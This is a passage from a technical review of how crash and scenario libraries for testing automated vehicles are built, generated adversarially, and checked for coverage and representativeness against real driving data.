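where $N_b$ is the number of crashes that should be in the band and $n_b$ is the number in the database. Suppose 90 of every 100 real crashes are minor, but a database of 100 has 20 minor and 80 severe ones. Each minor crash then gets a weight of 4.5 and each severe crash a weight of 0.125. The mix is now right, but the minor crashes still rest on 20 cases, and the whole database gives about as much precision as 25 equally weighted crashes.

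This formula fails if a band has no cases, because $n_b$ is then zero. For each crash in a reference set, Wu's alternative divides one unit of weight among the most similar crashes in the combined data. Crashes that are not among the closest matches to any reference crash get no weight.

The reference for severity is the SHRP2 distribution of delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. This choice makes sense because SHRP2 did not select crashes by damage or injury, but its sample is small. The earlier study of the car in front had only 83 speed profiles from SHRP2. If 2% of real crashes are very severe, a sample of 83 has nearly a one in five chance of containing none. CISS and GIDAS-PCM can show what severe crashes look like, but the estimate of how common they are still depends on SHRP2.

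Wu and colleagues meant their library to represent the United States, but they had only 37 American crashes with data on both vehicles, from SHRP2, and 861 German ones, from GIDAS-PCM. Reweighting corrects for differences in the variables it uses, but any other differences between German and American crashes remain.

Wu then fits probability distributions to the weighted data and draws new combinations of parameters. No single source contains all 12 parameters, so one distribution covers the six parameters of the front car and another covers five parameters from both cars. Wu matches draws from these two distributions using the two parameters they share. The three remaining parameters, all for the following driver, come from separate distributions. The simulator runs each combination, and Wu keeps only the runs that end in a crash after about five seconds.

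Discarding the other runs distorts the proportions again, so a final step adjusts the weights to match the reference distributions one parameter at a time, cycling through the parameters until all the distributions match. The result is a public library of 5,000 weighted rear-end crashes.

Wu and colleagues compared the library with the reference data in 61 statistical tests and found significant differences in only two, which arose because the driver model could not reproduce some very aggressive acceleration. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because about three of 61 independent tests at the 5% level would show a difference by chance even if the distributions were identical, and the weighting had already fitted the library to many of the same distributions. Delta-v, which showed no significant difference, is a better check because it results from the simulated impact and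 is not one of the 12 parameters. Because failing to find a difference does not prove that two sets are similar enough, Wu also developed a test of practical equivalence.

### How the wrong mix distorts estimates of safety benefit

Developers often estimate the benefit of a safety system by simulating a set of crashes without it, then running the same crashes with it and counting how many it prevents. The answer depends on the mix of crashes. Suppose automatic braking prevents 90% of minor rear-end crashes and 40% of severe ones:

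| Set of crashes | Minor | Severe | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 90% | 10% | 85% |
| In-depth crash database | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Simulation based on ordinary driving | 100% | 0% | 90% |

These figures are invented, but the errors go in the directions Wu describes. Scenarios derived mainly from ordinary driving make a system look more effective than it is, while those from in-depth crash databases can overstate the remaining risk and hide improvements in common, minor crashes. The simulation's headline figure is off by only five percentage points here, but the simulation contains no severe crashes, so it would not reveal that the system fails to prevent 60% of them. A developer who tunes the braking on such scenarios could improve the system's score without making the car much safer.

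Correcting the severity mix would remove the error in this example, because the prevention rate within each severity is known. In practice, that rate also depends on how realistic the simulated crashes are. The method starts from conflicts that would end in a crash without the system, so it cannot count crashes that the system causes, for instance by braking for no reason.

Wu's library covers only rear-end crashes in which both cars stay in lane. It has no steering, lane changes, third vehicles, weather or traffic signals, because the three sources do not record these consistently enough before a crash. Wu and colleagues also excluded a case in which the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake. In the 2004 data, the four scenarios in which the lead vehicle was stopped, decelerating, moving slowly or accelerating made up about 27% of crashes but only 15% of functional years lost. Wu expects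 the approach to extend to other crash types, such as junction crashes, but that would require much better records of how vehicles move sideways and respond to one another.

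## How realistic are scenarios produced by adversarial search and generative models?

Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no severe crashes, and few crash records are detailed enough to replay in a simulator, so researchers also generate dangerous scenarios by computer. Most methods start from a recorded traffic scene and change the movements of one or more other road users until the car under test crashes or nearly crashes.

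### Adversarial search as an optimisation

An adversarial search looks for the movement $\tau$ of another road user that gives the highest danger score after subtracting a penalty for implausible behaviour. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, write this as

$$R(\tau) = w_{\text{adv}}\,R_{\text{adv}}(\tau) - w_{\text{real}}\,P_{\text{real}}(\tau)$$

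$R_{\text{adv}}$ is high when the movement is likely to cause a crash or near miss, and $P_{\text{real}}$ grows as the movement departs from how people normally drive. The two weights set the trade-off between them. Nie and colleagues treat staying on the road as a fixed condition instead of a third term, because a path through a building is invalid no matter how dangerous it is.

A cut-in shows what happens as the penalty weakens. Suppose the test car is doing 100 km/h, the average gap is 18 metres, and real gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The danger score is the number of metres by which the gap falls short of 18, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the square of that shortfall. The search then settles on a shortfall of $1/(2\lambda)$ metres:

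| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Gap the search chooses | Danger score | Real cut-ins with a gap this small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 m | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.05 | 8 m | 10 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.033 | 3 m | 15 | 1 in 740 |

Cutting the penalty to a third triples the danger score but makes the cut-in more than 100 times rarer. With no penalty, the search reduces the gap to zero, and the other car drives into the side of the test car.

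The figures above are invented, but Nie and colleagues found the same pattern in scenes recorded by Waymo. As they raised the danger weight from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 50% to 76%, and the penalty for unnatural behaviour rose from 0.33 to 0.48 to 1.43. In one of their illustrations, a car that keeps to its lane at the lowest weight cuts in aggressively at the highest. The test car in this experiment replayed its recorded path and could not react. Attacks at the highest weight succeeded only 28% of the time against driving software that could react.

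### Three tests of realism

A generated scenario can pass or fail three separate tests:

- **It is physically possible.** A car that spins on the spot fails.
- **A person might do it.** A driver who accelerates steadily into another car, without ever braking or swerving, fails in all but a few cases.
- **It occurs at about the generated rate.** This applies to the whole set of scenarios. A 3-metre cut-in is possible, and some drivers do it, but a library in which half the cut-ins are that tight fails.

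Realistic rates matter for estimating risk but much less for finding faults.

### From AdvSim to world models

Early methods focused on physical possibility. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) altered the acceleration and steering of vehicles in recorded scenes, within the limits of a simple vehicle model. The altered vehicles also had to stay clear of the path that the human driver had originally taken, so every scene had at least one safe way through. The method simulated what the test car's laser scanner would then detect, ran the driving software, scored the outcome and used the score to choose the next alteration. With one altered vehicle per scene, four driving systems collided in an average of 32.8% of scenes, compared with about 14% of the original scenes. The collision rate in the original scenes may be high partly because each system planned five seconds ahead and could not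 revise its plan.

The scenarios were largely specific to the system they were built to defeat. One system, P3, collided in 32% of the scenes built to defeat it, but in only 7% to 14% of those built to defeat the other three, compared with 8.5% of the unaltered scenes. A library that is hard for one system may therefore be fairly easy for another.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a method that adds a check for human-like driving. It penalises movements that are improbable under a neural network trained on nuScenes, a public set of recorded city driving. The training data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce. The researchers therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for the vehicle closest to hitting the test car, which meant that this vehicle's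 movements had the weakest plausibility check. A simple rule-based planner collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, against 1.2% of the originals. A second search found a way to avoid 86.8% of those crashes, and the researchers discarded the rest.

Many generators from 2025 and 2026 are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into plausible traffic movement in small steps. A danger score can push those steps towards a crash. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses this kind of guidance to produce aggressive cut-ins and hard braking by the car ahead. Other methods use language models. *CrashAgent* (2025) uses them to turn written and illustrated crash reports into scenarios that a simulator can run.

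*CounterScene* (2026) uses a generative world model to predict how a whole scene will develop. It identifies the vehicle whose behaviour is keeping the scene safe and removes that behaviour, while everyone else still moves realistically. Over 8 to 10 seconds, it produced collisions in 22.7% of cases, compared with 12.3% for CCDiff, a diffusion-based method. CounterScene's vehicles also stayed closer to their recorded paths than CCDiff's did.

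*Video2Track* (2026) runs adversarial scenarios on a real test track. The language model GPT-6 extracts the manoeuvres from a video of real traffic, a diffusion model fits them to the track, and a computer-controlled car adjusts its speed to the car under test. The method measures danger by the time between the two cars' predicted arrivals at the point where their paths cross. In a real cut-in from one source video, the shortest such time was 1.90 seconds. The adversarial cut-ins averaged 0.48 seconds over five runs, and a conventional scripted test averaged 2.64 seconds. The adversarial cut-ins are physically possible, since real cars drove them, but the experiment gives no evidence of how often drivers leave so little time.

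### What a realism score measures

RiskFlow (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates each vehicle's acceleration and turning in one step, while competing diffusion models take 100. It then selects the vehicles with the shortest times to collision and adjusts their actions to bring them closer to other traffic while keeping them on the road. In 100 nuScenes scenes with five controlled vehicles, it produced a collision in 46% of them and scored 0.74 out of 1 for realism.

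The realism score averages four measures: the share of time vehicles spend off the road, their average distance from their recorded paths, their final distance from those paths, and how far their acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) differ from human driving. Li and colleagues rescale each measure so that the best result in their experiments is 1 and the worst is 0. A score of 0.74 therefore compares RiskFlow with the other methods tested and does not mean that its scenarios are 74% realistic. The two distance measures also favour vehicles that stay close to their recorded paths, and nobody crashed in the recordings. The score does not measure how often such scenarios occur.

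The score is still useful for comparing methods. STRIVE caused more collisions than RiskFlow in the same tests, but it scored lower on realism. When the number of controlled vehicles rose from two to ten, STRIVE's realism score fell from 0.62 to 0.14, and RiskFlow's fell from 0.92 to 0.58.

The collision rate is harder to interpret. With all guidance switched off, RiskFlow's underlying traffic model produced collisions in 49% of scenes, slightly more than the complete method did. The rate includes collisions between any two vehicles, so many of the complete method's collisions may be mistakes by the traffic model and not the result of the adversarial search.

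### CrashSim: borrowing human error from real crashes

CrashSim, described by Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, comes closest to checking all three kinds of realism. It starts with a nuScenes scene. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, receives a bird's-eye view of the scene, a written description and statistics on real crash types. The model picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash and suggests how the crash could happen.

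CrashSim next searches a small database of crashes and near-crashes, reconstructed from the SHRP2 recordings, for one that resembles the scene. It first matches the type of interaction, then the individual event, and finally an eight-second stretch of movement. It copies the last six seconds of the other driver's movement from the best match, recorded as changes in distance and heading every half second. It also copies the times when the danger arose, the driver made an emergency response and the vehicles collided. A diffusion model then generates the new scenario, guided to keep the chosen vehicle close to the copied movement and timing.

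CrashSim thus represents human error through the recorded movement of people who braked too late or too gently, but it does not model why they did so. Its "risk awareness" stage begins when the distance, closing speed or time to collision crosses a threshold, whether or not the driver had noticed anything.

Peng and colleagues compared the generated crashes with real ones, and repeated the comparison with parts of the method removed:

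| Measure | Real crashes | CrashSim | With one part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance over five broad crash types | 0 | 0.093 | 0.281 (no vision-language model) |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence over sixteen fine crash types | 0 | 0.078 | 0.185 (no vision-language model) |
| Share of the sequence taken up by the emergency response | 32% | 22% | 12% (no retrieved crashes) |

A total variation distance of 0.093 means that about 9% of the generated crashes would have to change type for the broad mix to match the real one. Jensen-Shannon divergence also measures the difference between two distributions, and is zero when they are identical. On both measures, CrashSim was much closer to the real mix than STRIVE or LD-scene, a diffusion model steered by a language model. In those two methods' scenarios, vehicles mostly accelerated into the conflict, whereas real drivers braked harder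 as the crash approached. CrashSim's drivers also braked, but their emergency responses were too short.

The match in crash types is less impressive than it looks because the vision-language model was given the real crash statistics in its instructions. Lane-change crashes were still too common because nuScenes contains many cars driving side by side. The statistics also come from NHTSA's 2007 typology, so even a perfect match would reproduce human drivers' crash shares and not an ADS's exposures.

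Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. During generation, the test car followed its recorded path and could not react. A planner that reacts will avoid some of these crashes, so its mix of crashes may differ from the one Peng and colleagues checked. The set works well for comparing planners. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst of five planners was 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes and 0.58 on nuCrash.

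### Which kinds of realism do papers check?

Most papers check that scenarios are physically possible, and many compare their vehicles' movements with human driving. Few check how often the scenarios occur.

| Work | Physically possible | A person might do it | Occurs at about the generated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (AdvSim) | Limits on acceleration and steering | No measure of the attacker's behaviour | Not checked |
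| Rempe and colleagues (STRIVE) | Acceleration; leaving the road | Probability under a traffic model; distance from the nearest recorded path | Not checked |
| Nie and colleagues | Vehicle movement; crossing road lines | Penalty for unnatural behaviour | Only distributions of speed, acceleration and turning |
| Li and colleagues (RiskFlow) | Leaving the road | Acceleration and jerk; distance from recorded paths | Not checked |
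| Peng and colleagues (CrashSim) | Leaving the road | Timing and strength of the response | Only the mix of crash types |

Results on the separate tests can conflict. Nie and colleagues found that the individual trajectories their method generated had low penalties for unnatural behaviour, but the set as a whole sometimes differed more from real driving than sets from rival methods did. They suggest that their method finds believable but rare manoeuvres.

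Measures of human likeness can also be crude. *RCG* (2025), which bases its attackers on real crashes, compares distributions of turning and acceleration but describes this as only "a rough proxy" for realistic behaviour. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) cites how often a rival method's vehicles leave the road as evidence that the method is unrealistic, but a car can stay on the road and still behave as no driver would. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier reviews it examined all identify the lack of standard measures for scenario quality as a problem.

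### Do unavoidable crashes waste effort?

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects that most generators count any collision as a success. They therefore mix crashes that the system should have avoided with crashes that no reasonable driver could have prevented. Engineers waste time trying to fix the unavoidable ones, but a generator can exclude many of them. AdvSim keeps one safe path open, and STRIVE discards crashes if its second search finds no way to avoid them. *SaFeR* (2026) builds a feasibility constraint into the generator and limits attackers to movements that are likely under its traffic model.

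How many crashes such a filter removes depends on how one defines "avoidable". *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions, counts a crash as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the test car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. This is a generous definition. If another car swerves into its path half a second before impact, the crash can count as avoidable because the road ahead was clear until then, even though the test car had no reason to brake before the swerve. *Teach-to-Crash* treats avoidability as only "weak evidence" of a fault that developers could correct.

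Tuning a car's planner on generated crashes can also make it worse in ordinary traffic. When Rempe and colleagues added generated scenarios to the data for tuning their planner, its collision rate in dangerous scenes fell from 68.6% to 51.4%, but its rate in ordinary scenes rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Ordinary scenes are far more common on the road, so the change could easily cause more crashes than it prevents. Adding a separate driving mode for dangerous situations brought the ordinary rate back to 4.6% and still lowered the dangerous-scene rate to 54.3%.

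Defenders of adversarial search reply that some faults are too rare to find any other way. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* reports that its scenarios exposed planner failures that standard benchmarks had missed. STRIVE's crashes pointed clearly to its test planner's inability to change lanes, but Rempe and colleagues already knew about that limitation. This result confirms that adversarial search can find a serious fault, but it doesn't show that the fault could be found only that way.

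Wang and colleagues retrained P3 with generated scenarios and cut its collision rate from 32.0% to 17.7% on adversarial scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% on ordinary ones. Retraining with difficult scenes selected from real recordings lowered the rate slightly more on ordinary scenes (to 7.0%) but less on adversarial ones (to 21.1%). Recordings were therefore enough to improve ordinary driving, while generated scenes reduced collisions more in situations that the recordings seldom contained.

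An implausible crash can still reveal a fault that matters in plausible traffic. A developer can test for this by strengthening the realism penalty again and checking whether the failure remains. In the earlier cut-in example, 1 in 44 cut-ins could trigger the fault if the car crashes at 8 metres as well as at 3, compared with 1 in 740 if it crashes only at 3 metres. Most generators do not supply these frequencies, although some learned test environments track real probabilities while making dangerous events more common.

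## How can the match between a library and the real world be measured?

Most generators don't supply frequencies, so testers have to measure separately how a library compares with real driving. They use one set of measures for coverage and another for representativeness.

### Coverage of the ODD and coverage of the data

A library built from recordings can have gaps because the recordings lack part of the ODD, such as snow, or because the scenario categories fail to capture something in the recordings. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measure these two kinds of gap separately. They try their metrics on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and find more than 200,000 scenarios from ten categories, such as cut-ins and braking by the car ahead.

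To measure coverage of the ODD, they attach tags to the scenarios and count how many scenarios in each category C carry each tag L. Writing that count as N(L, C), they define

$$\text{Coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{L}|\,|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{L}\sum_{C}\min\bigl(n,\,N(L,C)\bigr)$$

Here $|\mathcal{L}|$ and $|\mathcal{C}|$ are the numbers of tags and categories, and n is how many examples of each combination the tester wants. The minimum prevents a plentiful combination from making up for a scarce one.

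The 18 tags and ten categories form 180 combinations. Coverage is 100% for n = 10, since even the scarcest combination has 12 examples. For n = 100, the published counts give 96.6%. Nine combinations have fewer than 100 examples, and eight of them belong to the two categories in which the test car itself changes lane. For instance, only 17 of the scenarios in which the test car merges into an occupied lane have a vehicle alongside in the left-hand lane. None of the 18 tags describes weather, light or road layout, so even the 100% figure covers only the types, positions and movements of nearby vehicles.

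The other metrics measure how much of the recorded data the categories capture. About 75% of recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. For another metric, de Gelder and colleagues drew an imaginary box around the test car and calculated what share of the vehicles entering it played a main part in some scenario. All of them did when the box covered only the 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The share fell when the box included neighbouring lanes, and it was also much lower when the box extended behind the car, because only one of the ten categories involves a vehicle that can stay behind the car throughout. A library with these categories would therefore contain very little about tailgating. This is the most useful kind of result from a coverage metric because it shows the developer which category to add.

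The percentages are easy to misread. If the detection software wrongly reports many cut-ins, coverage of the data goes up. Some tag combinations can hardly occur, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, so coverage of tag combinations may be acceptable below 100%. Adding rare categories captures more of the data but tends to lower coverage of tag combinations, because each new category adds combinations with few examples.

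### Finer categories give lower scores

The 75% figure for recorded moments can be raised without adding any hazards to the library. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything that fitted the ten categories, and often there was no other vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would bring coverage to 100%. Replacing all ten categories with two, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would have the same effect.

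*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) classifies each segment of a recorded drive by the features present in it. Each feature is written as a logical formula that software can check against the recording, such as "the car obeys the speed limit at all times" or "a vehicle is ahead for most of the segment".

With n independent yes-or-no features, there are $2^n$ classes. Suppose a car turns left at a T-junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. Each of these three elements could have been different (the car could have gone straight on, for instance), so there are eight classes. One recording covers one of the eight, or 12.5%. Adding rain as a fourth feature would halve the coverage to 6.25%, and ten features would reduce it to about 0.1%, although the recording is the same. Many of those classes would be impossible, such as overtaking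 on a road with only one lane. Schallau and colleagues therefore arrange the features in a tree, which rules out impossible combinations before the classes are counted. The software can then list the possible classes missing from the recordings, which is more useful to a test engineer than the percentage.

A coverage score is meaningful only alongside its list of categories, and two libraries' scores are comparable only if both use the same list. Alexander and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a good coverage metric should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, sorts published metrics by these two properties. The metrics that can realistically reach 100% rely on a list of states, regions or scenarios drawn up beforehand, so they cannot register a hazard that nobody thought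 to list. Some of the other metrics can register such hazards. One is the number of distinct manoeuvre sequences in the recordings, tracked to see whether it levels off as more data are added. It cannot be turned into a percentage because nobody knows where it should level off.

A metric can also reach 100% while combinations of parameters remain untested. The review describes one that measures coverage of each continuous parameter separately. Suppose a tester divides speed into five bands and the gap in a cut-in into five bands. Five tests that pair the lowest speed with the smallest gap, the next speed with the next gap, and so on would cover every band of both parameters but only five of the 25 combinations. They would miss, for example, the highest speed with the smallest gap.

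### Estimating what nobody has recorded yet

The Good-Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates what share of scenarios belong to types that have not yet been recorded, without needing a complete list of types. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If 1,000 recorded scenarios include 37 types that occur only once, about 3.7% of future scenarios should be of types not in the recordings.

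To see why, take any one record out of the 1,000 and ask whether its type appears among the other 999. It is missing from them only if the record is one of the 37. So 3.7% of the records would have been a surprise to someone who had seen all the others, and the next record should have about the same chance of being one. In symbols, let $p_i$ be the true share of type i and N the number of records. Then

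$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i N\,p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The left side is the expected share of unseen types. The sum on the right is the expected number of types seen once.

If another 20 types occur exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the estimate's 95% margin of error at about 1.7 percentage points either way. The estimate also assumes that records are independent, which is rarely true of driving data. A car that passes the same odd roadworks every morning will record that type many times, so the type will not count as seen once, and the estimate will be too low for a fleet that drives elsewhere. The result also depends on how types are defined. The unseen share is 100% if each combination of exact speed and distance counts as its own type, because every record is then unique, and zero if the only type is "driving".

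*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a metric that, as de Gelder and colleagues describe it, estimates the number of scenario types that the tests have not addressed. The number of unseen types is harder to estimate than their share of driving. A thousand unseen types that each make up one scenario in a billion would add only one in a million to the unseen share, and no sample of practical size could show whether they exist.

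Unseen scenario types can cause most of the harm even when they make up a small share of scenarios. In the three-class example, pedestrians stepping out from behind vans made up 0.1% of scenarios but more than 80% of the risk, and 1,000 random records have a 37% chance of including none of them. Or suppose an ADS fails in one in a million scenarios of the types already seen and in one in 10,000 of the unseen types. With an unseen share of 3.7%, the unseen types would account for nearly 80% of all failures. Unseen types would plausibly be more dangerous, because developers have had no chance to prepare for them.

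A tester could estimate the unseen risk more directly by simulating each scenario type that appears only once in the records, adding up the failure probabilities and dividing by the total number of records. This is the same estimate, but with each type weighted by its failure probability instead of counted as one. The result may depend almost entirely on one or two records, and it can be no more accurate than the simulation.

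Unless we assume something about how dangerous the unseen scenario types are, the only safe limit on their contribution to risk is their share of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below one in ten million would take about 30 million fresh, independent records without a new type, by the same arithmetic as for crash-free miles. A company with a large fleet can at least directly count the records that fit no type in its library, as Waymo has done.

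### Distances between two sets of proportions

Representativeness requires a comparison of proportions, and for scenarios sorted into categories there are two common measures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use both. Let $p_k$ be the library's share of category k, $q_k$ the road's share, and $m_k$ the average of the two. Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence are

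$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|, \qquad D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

A total variation distance of 0.05 means that the probability of any set of categories, such as "all night driving in rain", differs by at most five percentage points between the library and the road. Jensen-Shannon divergence is harder to interpret. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the library lacks a category that occurs on the road, but it avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. For small differences, Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the mismatch, so its values are very small and can make the match look better than it is.

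Neither measure accounts for harm. In the three-class example, the library without pedestrians scores 0.001 on the first measure and about 0.0003 on the second.

### Continuous parameters and copied data

Speeds and gaps have no natural categories. If a library contains cut-ins at 18.1 and 22.3 metres and the road data contain cut-ins at 18.0 and 22.4 metres, no exact value occurs in both, so the total variation distance is 1 even though the sets are nearly the same. Sorting the gaps into bands would solve this but bring back the problem of where to set the boundaries.

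*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (De Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare two sets of scenarios. If each set is pictured as a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting how much earth has to move and how far. Changing a gap from 18.1 to 18.0 metres therefore changes the distance very little.

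This distance also works on all the parameters together. Among the generation methods that de Gelder and colleagues reviewed, only one came with a comparison to real driving, and it treated speeds and gaps separately, which can miss a complete mismatch. Suppose half of real cut-ins involve a fast car and a wide gap, and the other half a slow car and a narrow gap. A library that pairs fast cars with narrow gaps and slow cars with wide gaps, in equal numbers, would have the right speeds and the right gaps, but none of its scenarios would match a real cut-in.

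A generator could get a very good distance by copying the recordings it learned from. To prevent this, the metric uses two sets of real scenarios, a training set X that the generator learns from and a test set Z that it never sees. With G for the generated scenarios and W for the Wasserstein distance, the score is

$$M = W(Z,G) + \beta\,\bigl[\,W(Z,G) - W(X,G)\,\bigr]$$

Lower values are better. The second term is a penalty that grows if the generated scenarios lie closer to the training set than to the test set. Its weight, $\beta$, was 0.25.

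The data came from the same 63 hours on one prescribed route. For the scenario in which the car ahead brakes, there were 920 training and 230 test scenarios, and the generator produced 10,000 new ones. Copied training data and the best version of the generator had about the same plain Wasserstein distance. With the penalty, copying scored 0.97 and the generator 0.84 (lower is better). Replacing the generator's learned description of the braking with four hand-picked parameters and a smooth, preset speed curve raised the score to 2.65. Across different statistical distributions, scores ranged only from 0.84 to 1.00 with the learned description but from 2.31 to 4.76 with the hand-picked parameters, so even the best version with a preset curve scored much worse than the worst version with the learned description.

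These scores are useful only for comparing methods on the same data. Their units depend on how much weight the researchers gave each parameter, and even a perfect generator would not score zero against a test set of 230. The penalty detects copying, but not a bias that the training and test sets share. Both came from the same road, in daylight and good weather, so a generator that never produces a wet road would not get a worse score for it.

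### How close is close enough?

None of these measures has a built-in threshold for an acceptable match. A significance test cannot provide one, because with enough data it will detect a difference far too small to matter. Wu's test of practical equivalence instead checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore for a stated purpose.

The analyst first chooses what to compare, such as the severity of impact, and sets a range of differences too small to matter. Bayesian models of the library and the real-world data then give a probability distribution for the true difference between them. If the shortest interval containing 95% of that distribution lies entirely inside the range, the two are practically equivalent. If any part of the interval falls outside the range, the analyst cannot claim equivalence, though the cause may be too little data rather than a real mismatch.

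Wu compared the 5,000 generated rear-end crashes with 866 reconstructed ones from GIDAS-PCM on four measures. Only the front car's hardest braking was practically equivalent in the two sets, even though the difference was statistically significant. The change in the front car's speed on impact did not differ significantly, but it was not practically equivalent either. Wu chose the tolerances in this experiment to bring out the contrast between the methods, so the finding that one measure in four was equivalent is not an assessment of the German data.

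A later experiment uses more realistic tolerances for judging an automatic emergency braking system. Wu argues that the same statistical gap can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where it falls. For example, two synthetic datasets can differ from the real distribution of time to collision by the same maximum amount, but with the mismatch in one among the most urgent cases, where the braking system has to act, and in the other among drivers who began braking with plenty of time left.

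The method therefore divides the reference distribution into bands of equal probability and gives each band a weight $\omega_i$. The weights come from running the reference crashes again with the braking system active and seeing how much injury risk remains in each band. With $P_i$ for the reference share of band i and $\Delta P_i$ for the synthetic set's departure from it, the two test statistics are

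$$\theta_{\max} = \max_i \left|\frac{\Delta P_i}{P_i}\right|\omega_i, \qquad \Theta = \sum_i |\Delta P_i|\,\omega_i$$

The tolerance is 10% for the worst band and 5% for the total. Both apply to a band of weight 1, which in this experiment means an average 2% risk of at least moderate injury. Suppose there are five bands of 20% each, and the synthetic set has 21% of its cases in the most urgent band and 19% in the least urgent. Both of these bands are off by 5% in relative terms. If the most urgent band has a weight of 3, its deviation counts as 15% and the set fails. The same 5% error in the least urgent band alone, with a weight of 0.2, would count as 1%.

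If all the weights are 1, the total is twice the total variation distance, so the 5% tolerance corresponds to a distance of 0.025. Since the weights depend on the braking system, a library may be equivalent for one system and not for another, and a new software version could require a new check. The method tests each measure separately, so it can miss errors in how they combine. Wu acknowledges that the tolerances and the choice of measures still depend partly on expert judgement. The method also needs a trustworthy reference. Here the reference is Wu's own generated library, in which the frequency of severe crashes depends on a small American sample.

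### A skewed suite with a near-perfect score

An example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrates how much the measured match depends on the reference distribution. They divide driving into 32 categories using five two-level factors: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speed up to or above 50 km/h. They assume a real distribution in which, for instance, 60% of driving is on highways and 65% is by day.

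They then build a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately favours difficult conditions. They multiply the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3, night by 1.25, heavy traffic by 1.2 and low speed by 1.15, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The highway share, for example, falls from 60% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 1.3), or 53.6%. The effects multiply when the factors combine:

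| Category | Assumed real share | Share of the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear, day, light traffic, above 50 km/h | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| Urban, adverse weather, night, heavy traffic, up to 50 km/h | 1.7% | 3.2% |

Coverage is complete, because each of the 32 categories has at least 16 scenarios. But half the sum of the differences across all categories, the total variation distance, is 0.106, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.008. With every weight set to 1, the suite would miss Wu's tolerance for the total by a factor of four, and the second category in the table is 86% too common, when the tolerance is 10%.

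The paper nevertheless reports total variation distances between 0.001 and 0.005 and calls the suite "highly representative". The difference arises from how it estimates the real distribution. In practice nobody knows the real proportions, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine a prior belief about them with counts of observed driving. If $y_k$ is the prior share of category k, $c_k$ the number of observations in it and n the total number of observations, the estimate is

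$$\hat{q}_k = \frac{n_0\,y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}$$

The prior strength $n_0$ works like a number of imaginary observations. The paper uses values from 5 to 20 and reports the resulting range of distances as the uncertainty. The prior is the assumed real distribution, so it already lies 0.106 from the suite. What matters is where the observed counts come from:

| Prior strength | Distance reported | If observed counts match the assumed real proportions | If observed counts match the suite's proportions |
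|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0011 | 0.106 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.106 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.106 | 0.0013 |

The reported distances double each time the prior strength doubles, and they approach zero as the prior's influence disappears. That can happen only if the observed counts have the same proportions as the suite. The notation also suggests this, because the paper uses one symbol for both the suite's 1,600 counts and the observed counts, and it gives no separate real-world counts. The calculation thus compares the suite with its own proportions, shifted slightly by the prior. The reported distances are still about three and a half times the values in the last column, and the published probabilities do not explain the difference.

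Even if the real proportions exactly matched the suite's, 1,600 independent records would typically differ from them by about 0.05 by chance. A reported distance of 0.002 is much smaller, which suggests that the reference is not independent. The paper's range does not reveal this problem because it reflects only how strongly one believes the prior and leaves out sampling error.

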